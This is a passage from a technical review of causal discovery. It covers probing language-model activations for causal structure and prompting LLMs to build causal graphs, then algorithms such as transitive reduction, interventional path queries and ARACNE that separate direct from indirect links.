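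Ding and Zhang also tested harder examples, in which two variables had a direct link, a common cause, or only a correlation. A probe of Qwen2.5-14B classified all six types of question perfectly. None of the six had an intermediary, so the test shows whether the probe can tell causation from correlation, but not whether it can tell a direct cause from an indirect one. The probe also depended heavily on familiar wording. Leaving two closely matched types out of training reduced accuracy on one of them, a direct link, to 8.3%.

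Their version of the shuffled-label control shows why 50% can be the wrong baseline for a two-way choice. They gave each kind of cause and effect a random label and trained the probe on those labels. This control probe averaged between 64% and 69% across models, because some kinds appeared in both the training and test questions. The real probe scored 98% or more, so its advantage over the control was large, but only about two-thirds of its advantage over 50%.

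### Does the model use what the probe detects?

Activation patching tests this by replacing an internal activation with its value from another input. Sun and Kazakov found 80 pairs of runs that began with the same sequence of tools but differed in one arrow. When they copied the residual-stream vector at the first call of that arrow from one run into the other, the probe's prediction moved towards the source run's graph.

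That result is partly true by construction, because the probe takes the patched vector as an input. They therefore repeated the test using only activations at a later call, which they had not patched. Patching at layer 57 moved the prediction in the expected direction in 87.5% of pairs, but by only 0.008 on average. Patching at layer 41 moved it slightly in the opposite direction. The agent's next call never shifted towards the other run's choice, and the same was true in Llama-3.3-70B.

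So the model passes on some of the information that the probe detects, but there is no evidence from the experiment that the agent uses it to choose its calls. A plausible reason is that the agent needs the actual customer number, which attention can still retrieve from the text of the earlier output, whatever the patched vector contains. The probe may be detecting a by-product of the agent's work rather than something the agent uses to decide.

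Ding and Zhang found a direction in activation space that separated questions from their reversed versions. Removing it at layer 27 of a 7-billion-parameter model reduced the difference between the model's predictions for a question and for its reverse by 96%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But shifting the activations along the same direction didn't measurably improve the model's stated answers, which were right only about half the time on questions that contradicted common sense. The direction seems to be necessary for distinguishing a question from its reverse, but not enough to control the answer.

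Zhong and colleagues had some success in changing the model's behaviour. They paused Qwen3-4B partway through its reasoning and nudged its activations to bring the three probes' outputs closer to the correct graph. The nudge was at most 0.1% of the activations' size. They ran the model three times on each of 121 puzzles that it had originally got wrong. Without a nudge, it reached the right answer in 47 of the 363 attempts. One nudge raised this to 63, and three raised it to 73. Accuracy barely changed on puzzles that it had originally got right.

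This is evidence that something related to the probes affects the model's reasoning. It doesn't show that direct links in particular matter, because each nudge changed depth, distance and adjacency together. Clearer information about which statements come late in the proof might be enough to help. The gain was also measured against no nudge, and a comparison with random nudges of the same size would show how much of it came from the graph.

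### Are the direct coefficients themselves encoded?

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, removed most of these complications by training a small transformer on text about causal systems that they had written themselves. Every system has four variables in a fixed order, and follows the equation

V_j = U_j + w_jj + Σ w_ij · V_i

where the sum runs over the variables before V_j, U_j is a small random disturbance, w_jj is a constant, and w_ij is the direct effect of V_i on V_j. Each of the ten coefficients is −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 systems. A four-letter code identifies each one, but has no other connection to its coefficients.

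The training text was in an invented language. Some strings gave a system's code and noisy measurements, often after an intervention on one or two variables. Others gave the correct answers to counterfactual questions about what a variable would have been, given certain observations, if another had been set to a particular value. For 1,000 systems, the training text included measurements but no counterfactual answers. The transformer still answered counterfactual questions about these systems with an average error of 0.016, compared with 2.237 for always guessing the average.

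Answers this accurate require information about direct effects. If a question sets both V1 and V2 and asks for V3, V1 cannot affect V3 through V2, so the right answer depends on w13. The transformer could store the direct coefficients themselves or other information from which it can compute them.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte therefore trained linear decoders to read each coefficient from the residual stream at the end of the code. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For neighbouring variables, the best accuracies were 76% for w12, 77% for w23 and 69% for w34. For variables further apart, they were 67% for w13, 66% for w24 and 65% for w14. In the first few layers, most of the decoders did little better than guessing, as one would expect if the transformer has to look up an arbitrary code.

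These figures are well above chance, but they don't show whether the activations hold the direct coefficients or only the total effects. The total effect of V1 on V3 is w13 + w12 × w23. The relayed part, w12 × w23, is 0 in five systems out of nine, which makes the total and direct effects equal in those systems. Someone who knew only the total effect could guess w13 correctly in 19 systems out of 27, or 70%, slightly better than the decoder's 67%. The same calculation applies to w24. This ambiguity doesn't arise for neighbouring variables, whose direct and total effects are the same because nothing lies between them.

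Editing gives stronger evidence that the transformer uses the representation. In one example, Butkus and Kriegeskorte adjusted the activations in layer 3 until the decoder's output for w12 changed from 0 to 1. The transformer's answers then matched the correct answers for a system with only that coefficient changed. This is a little surprising, since the decoder for w12 was only 40% accurate at that layer. But V1 and V2 are neighbours, so the direct and total effects between them are identical, and this edit can't distinguish the two.

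Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that learning to predict text may be enough to produce an internal causal model. Arpit (2026), in *CausalNTP*, reports that, whatever order causes and effects appear in, transformers trained this way don't learn to base their predictions only on causally relevant tokens. The two findings are compatible, because a network can represent the right causes and still use other clues that help it predict. So finding a causal graph in the activations doesn't guarantee that the network's predictions follow that graph alone.

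Editing w13 would test both whether it represents a direct effect and whether the transformer uses it. A researcher could take a system in which w13 is 0, change the decoded value to 1, and then ask questions that fix V2 and vary V1. If the transformer uses w13 as a direct effect, its answer for V3 should rise by one for each unit increase in V1.

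## What language models answer when asked about pairs of causes

A researcher without access to a model's activations can ask it about causes in words. In the usual procedure, pairwise prompting, the researcher asks the model whether one variable causes the other for every pair in a list, and draws an arrow for each yes. A list of n variables has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 100 variables make 4,950 pairs. Some researchers ask about each direction separately, which doubles the number of questions. Others offer both directions and "neither" as options in a single question. Researchers then compare the resulting graph with one drawn by experts or measured in experiments.

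### Asking about parents or ancestors

In the chain from smoking through lung damage to breathlessness, the right answer about smoking and breathlessness depends on how the question is worded. "Does smoking cause breathlessness?" is ordinarily about ancestors, and "Does changing how much people smoke change how breathless they are?" is about the total effect. The answer to both is yes. "Does smoking directly cause breathlessness?" is about parents, so the answer depends on whether lung damage is on the list of variables, and a model given only the two names lacks that information.

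Early work did not distinguish direct from indirect causes when asking language models about pairs. *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* (Willig, Zečević and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3, Luminous and OPT with five wordings, such as "Are X and Y causally related?" and "Does X cause Y?", none of which included the word "directly". Luminous and OPT tended to link nearly every pair. GPT-3 tended to link fewer, and the graph built from its answers could change considerably with the wording.

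Willig and colleagues also posed abstract questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?" GPT-3 got 11 of 15 right, but began to fail when the chain had six variables. "Yes" is the correct answer to this example because A is an ancestor of C, but applying the same reasoning to smoking and breathlessness adds a false arrow to a graph of direct links.

### Twelve models and six published graphs

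In the largest study discussed here, Kumar and colleagues tested 12 openly available models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They used six published graphs with 7 to 186 variables, on subjects from lung disease to river ecology. They asked their question about each ordered pair of variables in five ways: with the variables' names alone, with definitions, with a request for reasoning, with five worked examples, and with worked examples that included reasoning. This came to about 2.5 million questions.

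The pairs with no arrow from A to B fall into three types. In relayed pairs, A affects B only through other variables. In reversed pairs, the arrow runs from B to A. The remaining pairs include unrelated variables, variables with a common cause, and pairs in which B is a distant ancestor of A. The table gives the share of each type for which the models wrongly answered yes. The last three columns count only answers with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100.

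| Type of pair | All wrong yeses | Confident, all styles | Confident, names only | Confident, worked examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relayed | 40.0% | 32.3% | 13.6% | 55.2% |
| Reversed | 36.0% | 30.4% | 16.9% | 46.4% |
| Other | 28.2% | 22.1% | 9.5% | 42.5% |

A model that identified parents perfectly would score 0% in every row, while one that identified ancestors perfectly would answer yes to every relayed pair and no to all the rest. The models tested did neither. They were more likely to answer yes when A affected B, and the gap between relayed and other pairs appeared in all six graphs, but they also answered yes to some pairs where A has no effect on B in the graph. Because most pairs in a large graph are of the third type, relayed pairs account for only about 9% of the false arrows.

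To find a chain, a researcher needs the models to answer yes more often for direct links than for relayed ones. The published results for each graph imply that the models said yes to about 51% of the true arrows and 40% of the relayed pairs. The six graphs contain 494 arrows and about 2,700 relayed pairs, so if A is upstream of B, there is about a 16% chance that the link is direct. A yes from one of these models raises that chance to only about 19%. These figures mostly reflect the largest graph, which describes nerve and muscle tests and supplies more than four-fifths of the pairs. Its variables have code-like names, and the models did worse on it than on any other graph.

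Discarding the less confident answers would not help much, since 81% of the wrong yes answers on relayed pairs had a confidence of at least 80. Checking for agreement between styles was somewhat more useful. For the larger models, keeping only the arrows that at least four of the five styles produced removed 45% of the arrows and raised the share of correct ones from 25% to 33%. But this also removed some correct arrows, and it does not remove the wrong arrows of a model that consistently treats relayed links as causes.

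### Worked examples and the word "directly"

Worked examples with reasoning produced the most confident mistakes, and the choice of examples may explain why. Two of them describe a chain and answer yes. In one, smoking causes lung cancer because carcinogens damage lung tissue, which leads to tumours. In the other, ultraviolet light causes skin cancer by damaging DNA and triggering mutations. The two examples that answer no pair exercise with income and height with intelligence. A model could learn from these examples to separate causes from unrelated variables, but none of them shows an indirect link with the answer no.

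The examples may also have encouraged yes answers in general. Three of the five end in yes, whereas only about one in 126 ordered pairs in the largest graph has an arrow. Giving the model worked examples with reasoning, rather than names alone, raised the rate of confident mistakes by 42 percentage points for relayed pairs, but also by 33 points for other pairs.

Kumar and colleagues describe all five prompt styles as asking whether A directly causes B, but the main question in their published templates is "does A cause B?" In three styles, "directly" appears only in the request for a confidence score, and in the style that just requests reasoning, it doesn't appear at all. The templates also have no place to list the other variables. So some of the yes answers for relayed pairs, where A affects B only through other variables, are correct answers to the question of whether A is an ancestor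 of B.

In a further experiment with clearer wording, four of the models had to choose between "Variable A directly causes Variable B", the reverse, and no direct link either way. On the largest graph, they still drew an arrow for between 13% and 91% of the pairs that should have had none, which suggests that wording was not the main problem. Llama-3.3-70B found 80% of the true arrows with this question, up from 8% with the original one, but it added so many false arrows that its graphs were further from the published ones. The results don't separate relayed pairs from the rest, so the models may have become better at recognising direct links while getting worse at rejecting unrelated pairs. Like the original question, this one didn't list the other variables.

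Kumar and colleagues caution that a "false" arrow is false only relative to the published graph. Each subject has one such graph, and the experts who drew it had to decide how finely to divide the causes. This matters most for the 40% figure, which depends on which intermediaries the experts included. It matters less for the reversed pairs, where the models contradict the direction of an arrow the experts drew.

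### Scoring the answers twice

Scoring a model's answers against two graphs can show whether it has reported only direct causes or indirect ones as well. One is the direct graph, and the other is its transitive closure, which has an arrow from every ancestor to each of its descendants. A chain of ten variables has 9 direct arrows and 45 ancestor pairs, so a model that reports every ancestor pair matches the closure perfectly, but only 20% of its arrows are in the direct graph. If it reports only parents, it matches the direct graph perfectly but finds only 20% of the closure. A model that scores badly against both graphs is wrong about the subject.

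Newsham, Kovačević and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Inference of Causal Structures in Biology*, made a comparison of this kind with 100 genes linked to cancer. Their reference graph came from experiments in which biologists suppressed one gene at a time in human cells and measured the activity of the others. The graph had an arrow from one gene to another if suppressing the first significantly changed the activity of the second. As with any intervention on a single variable, these arrows show ancestors rather than parents, so the graph doesn't separate direct from indirect effects.

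Researchers asked Gemma2-9B, a fairly small model, for the probability that one gene has a causal effect on another, for all 9,900 ordered pairs of genes. The question covered both direct and indirect effects, as did the standard used to score the answers. The best prompt, which mentioned the type of cancer and the type of measurement, reached an AUROC of only 0.625.

Newsham and colleagues then considered whether the model's answers might have reflected direct links, or a mixture of direct and indirect ones. They turned its probabilities into arrows, added an arrow wherever a path led from one gene to another, and scored the result again. If the model had identified direct causes accurately, adding the indirect ones should have raised the scores. But the scores generally fell, and the best was 0.607. Adding arrows to the experimental graph in the same way gave similar results.

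Closure can fail to improve the scores even if the model was reporting direct links rather than ancestors, because it multiplies mistakes. If a gene with ten ancestors gets a false arrow to a gene with ten descendants, closure can add up to 120 more false arrows. A model only slightly better than guessing makes many such mistakes, and these could hide any benefit from filling in real chains. Closure improved the scores for some prompts that included extracts from research articles. Newsham and colleagues suggest that the articles may have helped the model find direct links, but with scores this low the evidence is weak.

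In one explanation, the model made the opposite mistake from the one in the 12-model study, treating a question about any causal effect largely as if it were about a direct one. In the experiments, suppressing the gene ATR changed the activity of the gene CD47. When asked to reason about this pair, the model judged an effect unlikely, partly because it knew of no direct interaction or pathway between them. So however the question is worded, a researcher cannot assume that a yes means "ancestor" or that a no means only "not a parent".

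### Was this confusion GPT-4's main error?

Ban, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Structure Learning Supervised by Large Language Model*, wrote that the main limitation of language models in this task is that they confuse direct causes, indirect causes and correlations. They gave GPT-4 pairs of variables from eight published graphs and offered four answers: changing the first variable causes a change in the second, the reverse, no correlation, or uncertain.

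Averaged over the eight graphs, 39% of the pairs for which GPT-4 chose the first answer had a direct arrow in that direction. Another 30% had an indirect link in that direction, and 20% had no causal path. In most of the rest, the influence ran the other way. These shares varied widely between graphs. In an 8-variable graph about lung disease, half of the pairs had an indirect link and 6% had no causal path. In a 37-variable graph about monitoring hospital patients, the figures were 28% and 37%.

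In the same paper, Ban and colleagues trace GPT-4's major errors to unconnected pairs, of which it got 56% wrong in a sample. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because "changing the first causes a change in the second" counted as the right answer for relayed pairs in that sample, so confusing direct with indirect causes couldn't count as an error. That marking was fair given the literal meaning of the question, and GPT-4's answers about relayed pairs become mistakes only when someone draws them as direct arrows.

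### Showing the model the whole list

Some remedies work on the answers afterwards, for example by checking whether they are compatible with one another. Others change the question by asking about three variables at a time to get a causal order, or by including the full list of variables, which pairwise prompts leave out.

Ban and colleagues report results from an earlier method that gave GPT-4 the complete list of variables and asked for the causal statements it was most confident about. On the two smallest graphs, with 5 and 8 variables, all 14 statements were correct. On the largest, with 48 variables, 17 were correct and 17 were wrong. A statement counted as correct if any path led from the cause to the effect, even an indirect one. Because language models had trouble telling direct causes from indirect ones, the method treated the statements as claims about ancestors and used a separate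 algorithm to find the arrows from data.

Jiralerspong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models*, split the task into smaller steps. Their method, breadth-first prompting, starts from the variables that have no causes and works outwards:

1. Describe all the variables to the model and ask which ones no other variable affects. Put these in a queue.
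2. Take the first variable in the queue, show the model the arrows found so far, and ask which variables this one causes.
3. Draw an arrow to each variable that the model names, unless the arrow would create a loop. Add any new variables to the end of the queue.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty.

Each variable comes to the front of the queue at most once, so n variables take about n questions. A graph of 221 variables about nerve pain takes roughly 221 questions instead of 24,310.

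Breadth-first prompting can also produce far fewer false arrows than pairwise prompting. On the 8-variable lung disease graph, the published scores imply that GPT-4 found 7 of the 8 true arrows with either method, but added 13 false ones with pairwise prompting and none with breadth-first prompting. The false arrows may well have been mostly relayed links, since the graph has 10 relayed pairs and an expert who perfectly identified every variable's ancestors would draw those as well as the 8 true arrows, for a total of 18. But the graph is a textbook example that GPT-4 may have seen in training. Kumar and colleagues checked their 12 models for familiarity with the six graphs, and only a 7-variable version of this one raised suspicion, with five of the models.

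On a graph of 20 variables about heart disease in newborns, the two methods did equally well when GPT-4 had no data. With each method, GPT-4 drew 27 arrows, of which about 12 were correct. On the nerve pain graph, GPT-4 drew 331 arrows with breadth-first prompting. About 190 of them were correct, and the true graph has 770 arrows.

No step in the procedure removes indirect links. Jiralerspong and colleagues ask GPT-4 which variables the current one causes, without limiting the question to direct effects. If GPT-4 names both lung damage and breathlessness as effects of smoking, the procedure adds both arrows to the graph. The loop check doesn't catch the arrow from smoking to breathlessness, because an arrow from an ancestor to its descendant never creates a loop. GPT-4 could use the list of variables to leave out that arrow, but the procedure doesn't require it to.

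### Asking only about links that the data support

Ban and colleagues reversed the roles, using data to propose the arrows and GPT-4 to check them. An algorithm first finds the graph that best fits a set of measurements. GPT-4 then judges each arrow in that graph, choosing from the four answers described above. If the answer is that the arrow runs the wrong way, the algorithm must include the reverse arrow. If the answer is that there is no link, the algorithm must leave the pair unconnected. The algorithm then fits a new graph, and the cycle repeats until GPT-4 makes no more corrections.

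If GPT-4 agrees with an arrow, the algorithm adds no constraint. Ban and colleagues chose this rule because GPT-4 also agrees with arrows that represent indirect links. For example, it readily confirms that smoking affects breathlessness, so if its agreement made arrows compulsory, a false direct arrow between the two would become permanent. Under their rule, the algorithm can still drop the arrow in a later round if the data no longer support it.

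Limiting the questions in this way uses GPT-4 for a task it does well. In the sample of pairs, it chose the right direction for 70% to 100% of direct links, depending on the graph. Most causal graphs are sparse, so the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables. Ban and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 makes about 0.1 wrong corrections per variable with this method, compared with 0.36 per pair when it judges every pair. For 37 variables, that is about 4 wrong corrections instead of 240.

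Across two algorithms, eight graphs and two sample sizes per graph, the checks reduced the average number of wrong arrows in every case but one, where it stayed the same. In one run on the newborn heart disease graph, errors fell from 12 to 3. GPT-4 imposed seven correct constraints and two wrong ones, and the algorithm corrected three more arrows by itself once the others were in place.

The method needs measurements of all the variables to separate direct links from indirect ones, so the finished graph is a better guide to the subject than to what GPT-4 has learned about it. When the data are too sparse to show that a link is indirect, GPT-4 is unlikely to help. On average, about 7% of the arrows the algorithm first proposed joined variables with no direct link. If one of these runs from smoking to breathlessness, GPT-4 will probably answer, correctly, that changing smoking habits changes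 breathlessness, and the arrow will stay.

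## Recovering the chain from an order of causes

Suppose a model correctly answers every question about whether one variable affects another. A researcher who draws an arrow for each yes will draw too many. A simple procedure called transitive reduction removes the extra arrows, leaving the graph with the fewest arrows in which every variable keeps the same ancestors.

### Deleting arrows that a longer path can replace

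Take a chain of four variables in which smoking causes lung damage, lung damage causes breathlessness, and breathlessness causes inactivity. A perfect expert says yes to six pairs. The reduction then has two steps:

1. Sort the variables so that every arrow points forwards. Here it's enough to count the arrows leaving each variable: three for smoking, two for lung damage, one for breathlessness and none for inactivity.
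2. For each arrow, look for a longer path between the same two variables. If there is one, delete the arrow.

Sorting speeds up the second step, because anything that relays an effect must come between the cause and the effect in the order.

| Arrow | Longer path | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking → lung damage | none | keep |
| Lung damage → breathlessness | none | keep |
| Breathlessness → inactivity | none | keep |
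| Smoking → breathlessness | through lung damage | delete |
| Lung damage → inactivity | through breathlessness | delete |
| Smoking → inactivity | through lung damage and breathlessness | delete |

The three remaining arrows form the chain. In the earlier example of pollution, smoking and cancer, the same procedure deletes the expert's four false arrows and keeps the four true ones.

Alfred Aho, Michael Garey and Jeffrey Ullman introduced the procedure in *The Transitive Reduction of a Directed Graph* (1972). A graph with no loops has exactly one transitive reduction. MathWorld's *Transitive Reduction* gives a rule that helps to explain why. The reduction keeps the arrow from a to b if a comes before b and no c comes between them. When nothing on the list lies between two variables, only a direct arrow can account for the effect, so every graph that fits the answers must contain it. The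 direct arrow is unnecessary if another variable lies between them, because a series of shorter steps already accounts for the effect.

This guarantee fails when the answers form a loop. If A, B and C all affect one another, then A → B → C → A and A → C → B → A fit the answers equally well, and each uses three arrows. This is a practical problem because language models often give answers that form loops.

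### Real shortcuts disappear too

Suppose smoking also causes breathlessness directly, so that the equation for X3 in the numerical chain becomes

X3 = 0.5 · X2 + 0.3 · X1 + U3.

The total effect of X1 on X3 is now 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7, of which 0.3 is direct. The expert gives the same three yes answers as before, so the reduction deletes the arrow from X1 to X3, even though the direct effect now exists. It would delete any shortcut edge, however strong, because it always returns the sparsest graph that fits the answers.

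If the answers are correct, every arrow that remains after the reduction is direct, but a deleted arrow may be either direct or indirect. A researcher could reasonably report the remaining arrows as established and the deleted ones as undecided.

Wrong answers do more damage, because a single one can put two errors in the recovered graph. Smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer, neither of which affects the other. If a model wrongly labels yellow fingers as a cause of lung cancer, its answers include a longer path from smoking to cancer through yellow fingers. The reduction then deletes the true arrow from smoking to cancer and keeps the false one from yellow fingers to cancer. Errors like this could be common, since the models that Kumar and colleagues tested made many mistakes on pairs that had neither a relayed link nor a reversed arrow.

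### Machines without shortcuts

The reduction is exact when the system can't contain shortcut edges. *Causal Discovery in Action* (Panayiotou and Şimşek, 2026) studies chain reactions like those in Rube Goldberg machines, where a ball might hit a domino that presses a button that opens a gate. The experimenter holds one object still, starts the machine and records which objects move. Anything downstream of the held object stays still.

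Their proof that this recovers the whole graph relies on several assumptions:

- One object starts the reaction, and each of the others has exactly one direct trigger, though an object may trigger several others. The graph is therefore a tree.
- An object never moves unless its trigger has moved.
- An object may fail at random even when its trigger works, but it has some chance of moving.
- The experimenter can block any single object without disturbing the rest, and can see without error which objects moved.

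Under these assumptions, an object is downstream of the blocked one if and only if it has no chance of moving during the block. Blocking each object in turn reveals every object's ancestors and descendants, and the reduction turns them into a graph. It deletes no true arrows, because a true shortcut arrow would give its target two direct triggers, which a tree doesn't allow.

With a limited number of runs, the method treats an object as downstream if it never moved while the other was blocked. It can't miss a true descendant, but it can mistake an object that happened to fail every time for one. If q is the smallest chance that an object moves while something not upstream of it is blocked, the probability of this mistake for a given pair after n runs is at most exp(−qn). For N objects, the probability of getting every ancestor relation right is at least 1 − δ if the experimenter blocks each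 object at least

(1/q) · (log(N(N−1)) + log(1/δ))

times. In a machine of 24 objects where q is 0.185, 51 runs per object guarantee a 95% chance of success. With 48 objects and the same q, the figure rises only to 58.

These are worst-case figures, and Panayiotou and Şimşek needed far fewer runs in a physics simulator. They built six machines and shifted the objects' starting positions at random, so that the reaction sometimes failed. For each machine, they looked for the number of runs per object that recovered the exact graph in at least 95 of 100 repetitions. The table gives the results for the largest shifts they tried. "Wrong links" is the average number of missing or extra links, ignoring direction. The last column is for the better of two methods based only on observing the machine, with perfect information about collisions and timing.

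| Machine | Objects | Blocked runs per object | Wrong links, blocking | Wrong links, watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal chain | 4 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Sequential chain | 11 | 1 | 0.07 | 2.57 |
| Parallel triggers | 12 | 2 | 0.02 | 5.55 |
| Intertwined mechanisms | 13 | 2 | 0.02 | 4.95 |
| Linear slot machine | 16 | 2 | 0.03 | 7.00 |
| Large slot machine | 24 | 2 | 0.09 | 11.00 |

Watching fails when two buttons go down at once or when a button releases something at a distance, because timing and collisions no longer identify the trigger. Surprisingly, the blocking method had the most difficulty with the smallest machine, where it needed up to four runs per object when the shifts were smaller.

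The assumption that each event has a single trigger matters most. Suppose A triggers B, and C needs both A and B. Blocking A stops B and C, and blocking B stops C, as in the chain A → B → C, so the method misses the arrow from A to C. If either A or B is enough to trigger C, blocking B does not stop C, and the method misses the arrow from B to C. Ablation blocks a component of a neural network in a similar way, but the network is not a tree, because most components take input from many earlier ones and still produce output when one of those is disabled.

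### Restoring the shortcuts

Bello and Honorio (2017), in *Learning Causal Bayes Networks Using Interventional Path Queries in Polynomial Time*, allow any graph without loops and later restore the direct arrows that the reduction removes. They begin with path queries, which test whether any path of arrows leads from one variable to another. The experimenter sets the first variable to different values and checks whether the distribution of the second changes. Intervening on each variable in turn while observing all the others answers the queries for every pair. The number of samples per query grows logarithmically with the number of variables.

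The reduction is correct even if the experimenter misses relayed effects, as long as they detect every direct link and never report a path where there is none. In the four-variable chain, suppose the experiment detects the three direct links and the effect of smoking on inactivity, but misses the other two relayed effects. The reduction still deletes the arrow from smoking to inactivity, because the path through lung damage and breathlessness remains. It therefore doesn't matter if effects fade along the chain, provided that the direct effects are detectable. The method does assume faithfulness, since the experiment would miss a direct effect that an indirect one cancels.

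The reduced graph supplies a causal order and at least some of each variable's parents. To find the missing parents of a variable Y, Bello and Honorio proceed as follows:

1. Go back through the variables that come before Y, starting with the nearest.
2. For each candidate X, fix all of Y's other known parents by intervention, and then change X.
3. If Y responds, draw an arrow from X to Y and include X among Y's known parents from then on.

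In the example with the shortcut, the reduction leaves X1 → X2 → X3, so X2 is the only known parent of X3. With X2 fixed, raising X1 by one unit raises X3 by 0.3, so the procedure restores the arrow from X1 to X3. In the pure chain, X3 wouldn't change.

Testing the nearest candidate first prevents false arrows. Suppose the true graph is A → B → C → D with a shortcut from B to D. The reduction deletes the shortcut, leaving C as the only known parent of D. If the experimenter fixed C and tested A first, changing A would change D through B, and the experimenter would wrongly add an arrow from A to D. Testing B first restores the shortcut, so the experimenter then fixes both B and C when testing A, and changing A has no effect on D.

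The repair can take many experiments, each on several variables at once. When the variables are discrete, the experimenter may have to try every combination of values for the known parents, because a cause may have an effect only in some of them, just as the gas level matters only when the igniter is on. Ten parents with two values each have 1,024 combinations. In a linear system, one setting is enough. There may not be much to repair, though, since Bello and Honorio found that most of the arrows in several benchmark graphs remained after the reduction.

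### Dropping the weakest side of a triangle

Biologists face a similar problem when they measure the activity of thousands of genes without intervening on them. The data show how strongly each pair of genes is associated, but not the direction of any effect, so there are no arrows to sort. *ARACNE* (Margolin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2006) uses the strengths of the associations instead.

Their method first computes the mutual information between each pair of genes and discards pairs below a threshold. Then, in every group of three genes that are all linked to one another, it removes the weakest link. This step is justified by the data processing inequality. As *minet* notes, the inequality means that an indirect link can be no stronger than either of the two links it passes through.

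*ARACNE* illustrates the rule with four genes in a line, where all six pairs are likely to be associated. The rule also works on the earlier chain with coefficients of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, where no single cut-off could separate direct links from relayed ones. Correlations can stand in for mutual information here if the variables are normally distributed. Among X1, X2 and X3, the weakest link is X1–X3, at 0.81. Among X2, X3 and X4, it is X2–X4, at 0.27. The link X1–X4, at 0.243, is the weakest in both of its triangles. Removing these three links leaves the chain, but without directions. The rule removes a relayed link of 0.81 and keeps a direct link of 0.3 because it compares each link only with the others in the same triangle.

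The method recovers the network perfectly if the true network is a tree, all interactions are between pairs and the mutual information is exact. Margolin and colleagues report that it also works well in practice on networks with loops, but it makes errors when three variables are all directly linked to each other. With X3 = 0.5 · X2 + 0.3 · X1 + U3, the correlations are 0.8 for X1–X2, 0.74 for X2–X3 and 0.7 for X1–X3, so the method deletes the shortcut, as transitive reduction would. With a stronger shortcut, it can delete part of the chain instead. If X2 = 0.5 · X1 + U2 and X3 = 0.3 · X2 + 0.6 · X1 + U3, the weakest correlation is the 0.5 between X1 and X2, which are neighbours in the chain.

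The errors can be worse when an effect travels by several routes. In the earlier example where G acted on C only through three intermediaries, G correlated more strongly with C than any intermediary did, and even more strongly with each intermediary. In every triangle of G, C and one intermediary, the weakest link is therefore the direct one between the intermediary and C. The rule deletes all three direct links to C and keeps the false one from G.

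Setting a tolerance makes the rule more cautious, so it removes the weakest link only if that link is weaker than the others by some margin. According to *Microglia recapitulate a hematopoietic master regulator network*, a tolerance of 0 breaks every triangle, a tolerance of 1 breaks none, and the recommended values are between 0 and 0.15. *Comparison of co-expression measures* suggests choosing the tolerance according to how precisely the data determine the mutual information. A higher tolerance keeps some real triangles intact but also keeps some relayed links.

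### Asking for an order instead of a graph

A perfect expert's answers about pairs of variables give the right causal order, with every cause before its effects, even when they give the wrong graph. Vashishtha and colleagues prove that this holds whatever other variables the expert has in mind for each pair, and therefore recommend asking for an order. Smoking comes before breathlessness whatever else is on the list, although the other variables can affect whether it counts as a direct cause. In a simulation with six variables, however, graphs consistent with the correct order differed from the true graph by 0 to 14 arrows.

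Language models are not perfect experts, and their answers about pairs often form loops. If a model says that A causes B, B causes C and C causes A, no order satisfies all three answers. Vashishtha and colleagues reduce this problem by asking about three variables at a time:

1. Form every possible group of three variables.
2. Ask the model to draw the arrows within each group without making a loop.
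3. For each pair, count the votes from all the groups that contain it: an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or no arrow. The majority wins, and a stronger model breaks ties.
4. Remove any loops in the combined graph by deleting arrows on which the votes were most divided, and then read off an order.

Twenty variables make 1,140 groups of three, compared with 190 pairs, and each pair gets 18 votes. The ban on loops can also prevent some mistakes. If a model's output has A causing C and C causing B, it cannot also have B causing A. Vashishtha and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this restriction lowers the chance of an error on the last pair.

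They tested the method with GPT-3.5, now an old model, on graphs drawn by experts. They also tried an improved pairwise prompt that listed all the variables, gave worked examples and asked for reasoning. In the table, "backward" arrows are true arrows whose effect comes before its cause in the model's order, and "wrong" arrows are missing, extra or reversed in the model's graph.

| Subject | Loops, simple pairs | Loops, improved pairs | Loops, triplets | Backward arrows, triplets | Wrong arrows, triplets |
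|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung disease | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Newborn heart disease | over 3,000 | over 500 | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Covid-19 | over 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 684 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 28 |
| Nerve pain | over 5,000 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 24 |

The triplet graphs have no loops partly because the last step of the method removes any that remain, so backward arrows are a fairer test. For Covid-19, triplets gave a perfect order even though the graph had 30 wrong arrows, which supports asking about order. The improved pairwise prompt also gave a perfect order for Covid-19, and it produced 6 backward arrows for Alzheimer's disease against 4 for triplets, so part of the gain may come from giving the model more information. On a five-variable graph about cancer, simple pairs produced no backward arrows and triplets produced one. For nerve pain, the triplet method left 13 of the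 22 variables without any arrows.

Removing loops doesn't guarantee a good order either. For newborn heart disease, GPT-4 produced over 10,000 loops when asked about pairs, while the small models Phi-3 and Llama-3 8B produced none when asked about triplets. But the small models' orders had 17 and 12 backward arrows, respectively.

Vashishtha and colleagues also tried both methods on 15 people with some scientific training but none in causal reasoning. Questions about pairs led to loops in two of the four graphs, while questions about triplets led to none. However, the comparison was biased towards triplets because an oracle that knew the true graph settled the tied votes.

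Triplets don't reliably separate direct from indirect causes. A person who sees smoking, lung damage and breathlessness together can leave out the arrow from smoking to breathlessness, but most triplets that contain smoking and breathlessness don't contain lung damage. In a chain of ten variables, each pair appears in eight triplets. For two variables two steps apart, only one of those triplets includes the intermediary, so even a perfect expert would vote seven to one for the false arrow. Across the whole chain, a majority vote would put a false arrow between 21 of the 36 pairs linked only through intermediaries, and another 5 would be tied.

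### Choosing what to adjust for

An order is enough to estimate total effects from ordinary observations. To estimate the effect of X on Y, a researcher has to compare cases that are alike in whatever influences both, which statisticians call adjusting for those variables. If no cause outside the list acts on more than one variable in it, the researcher can adjust for every variable that precedes X in the order. These include all of X's parents, so adjusting for them removes any association that comes from shared causes. X affects none of them, so its whole effect remains.

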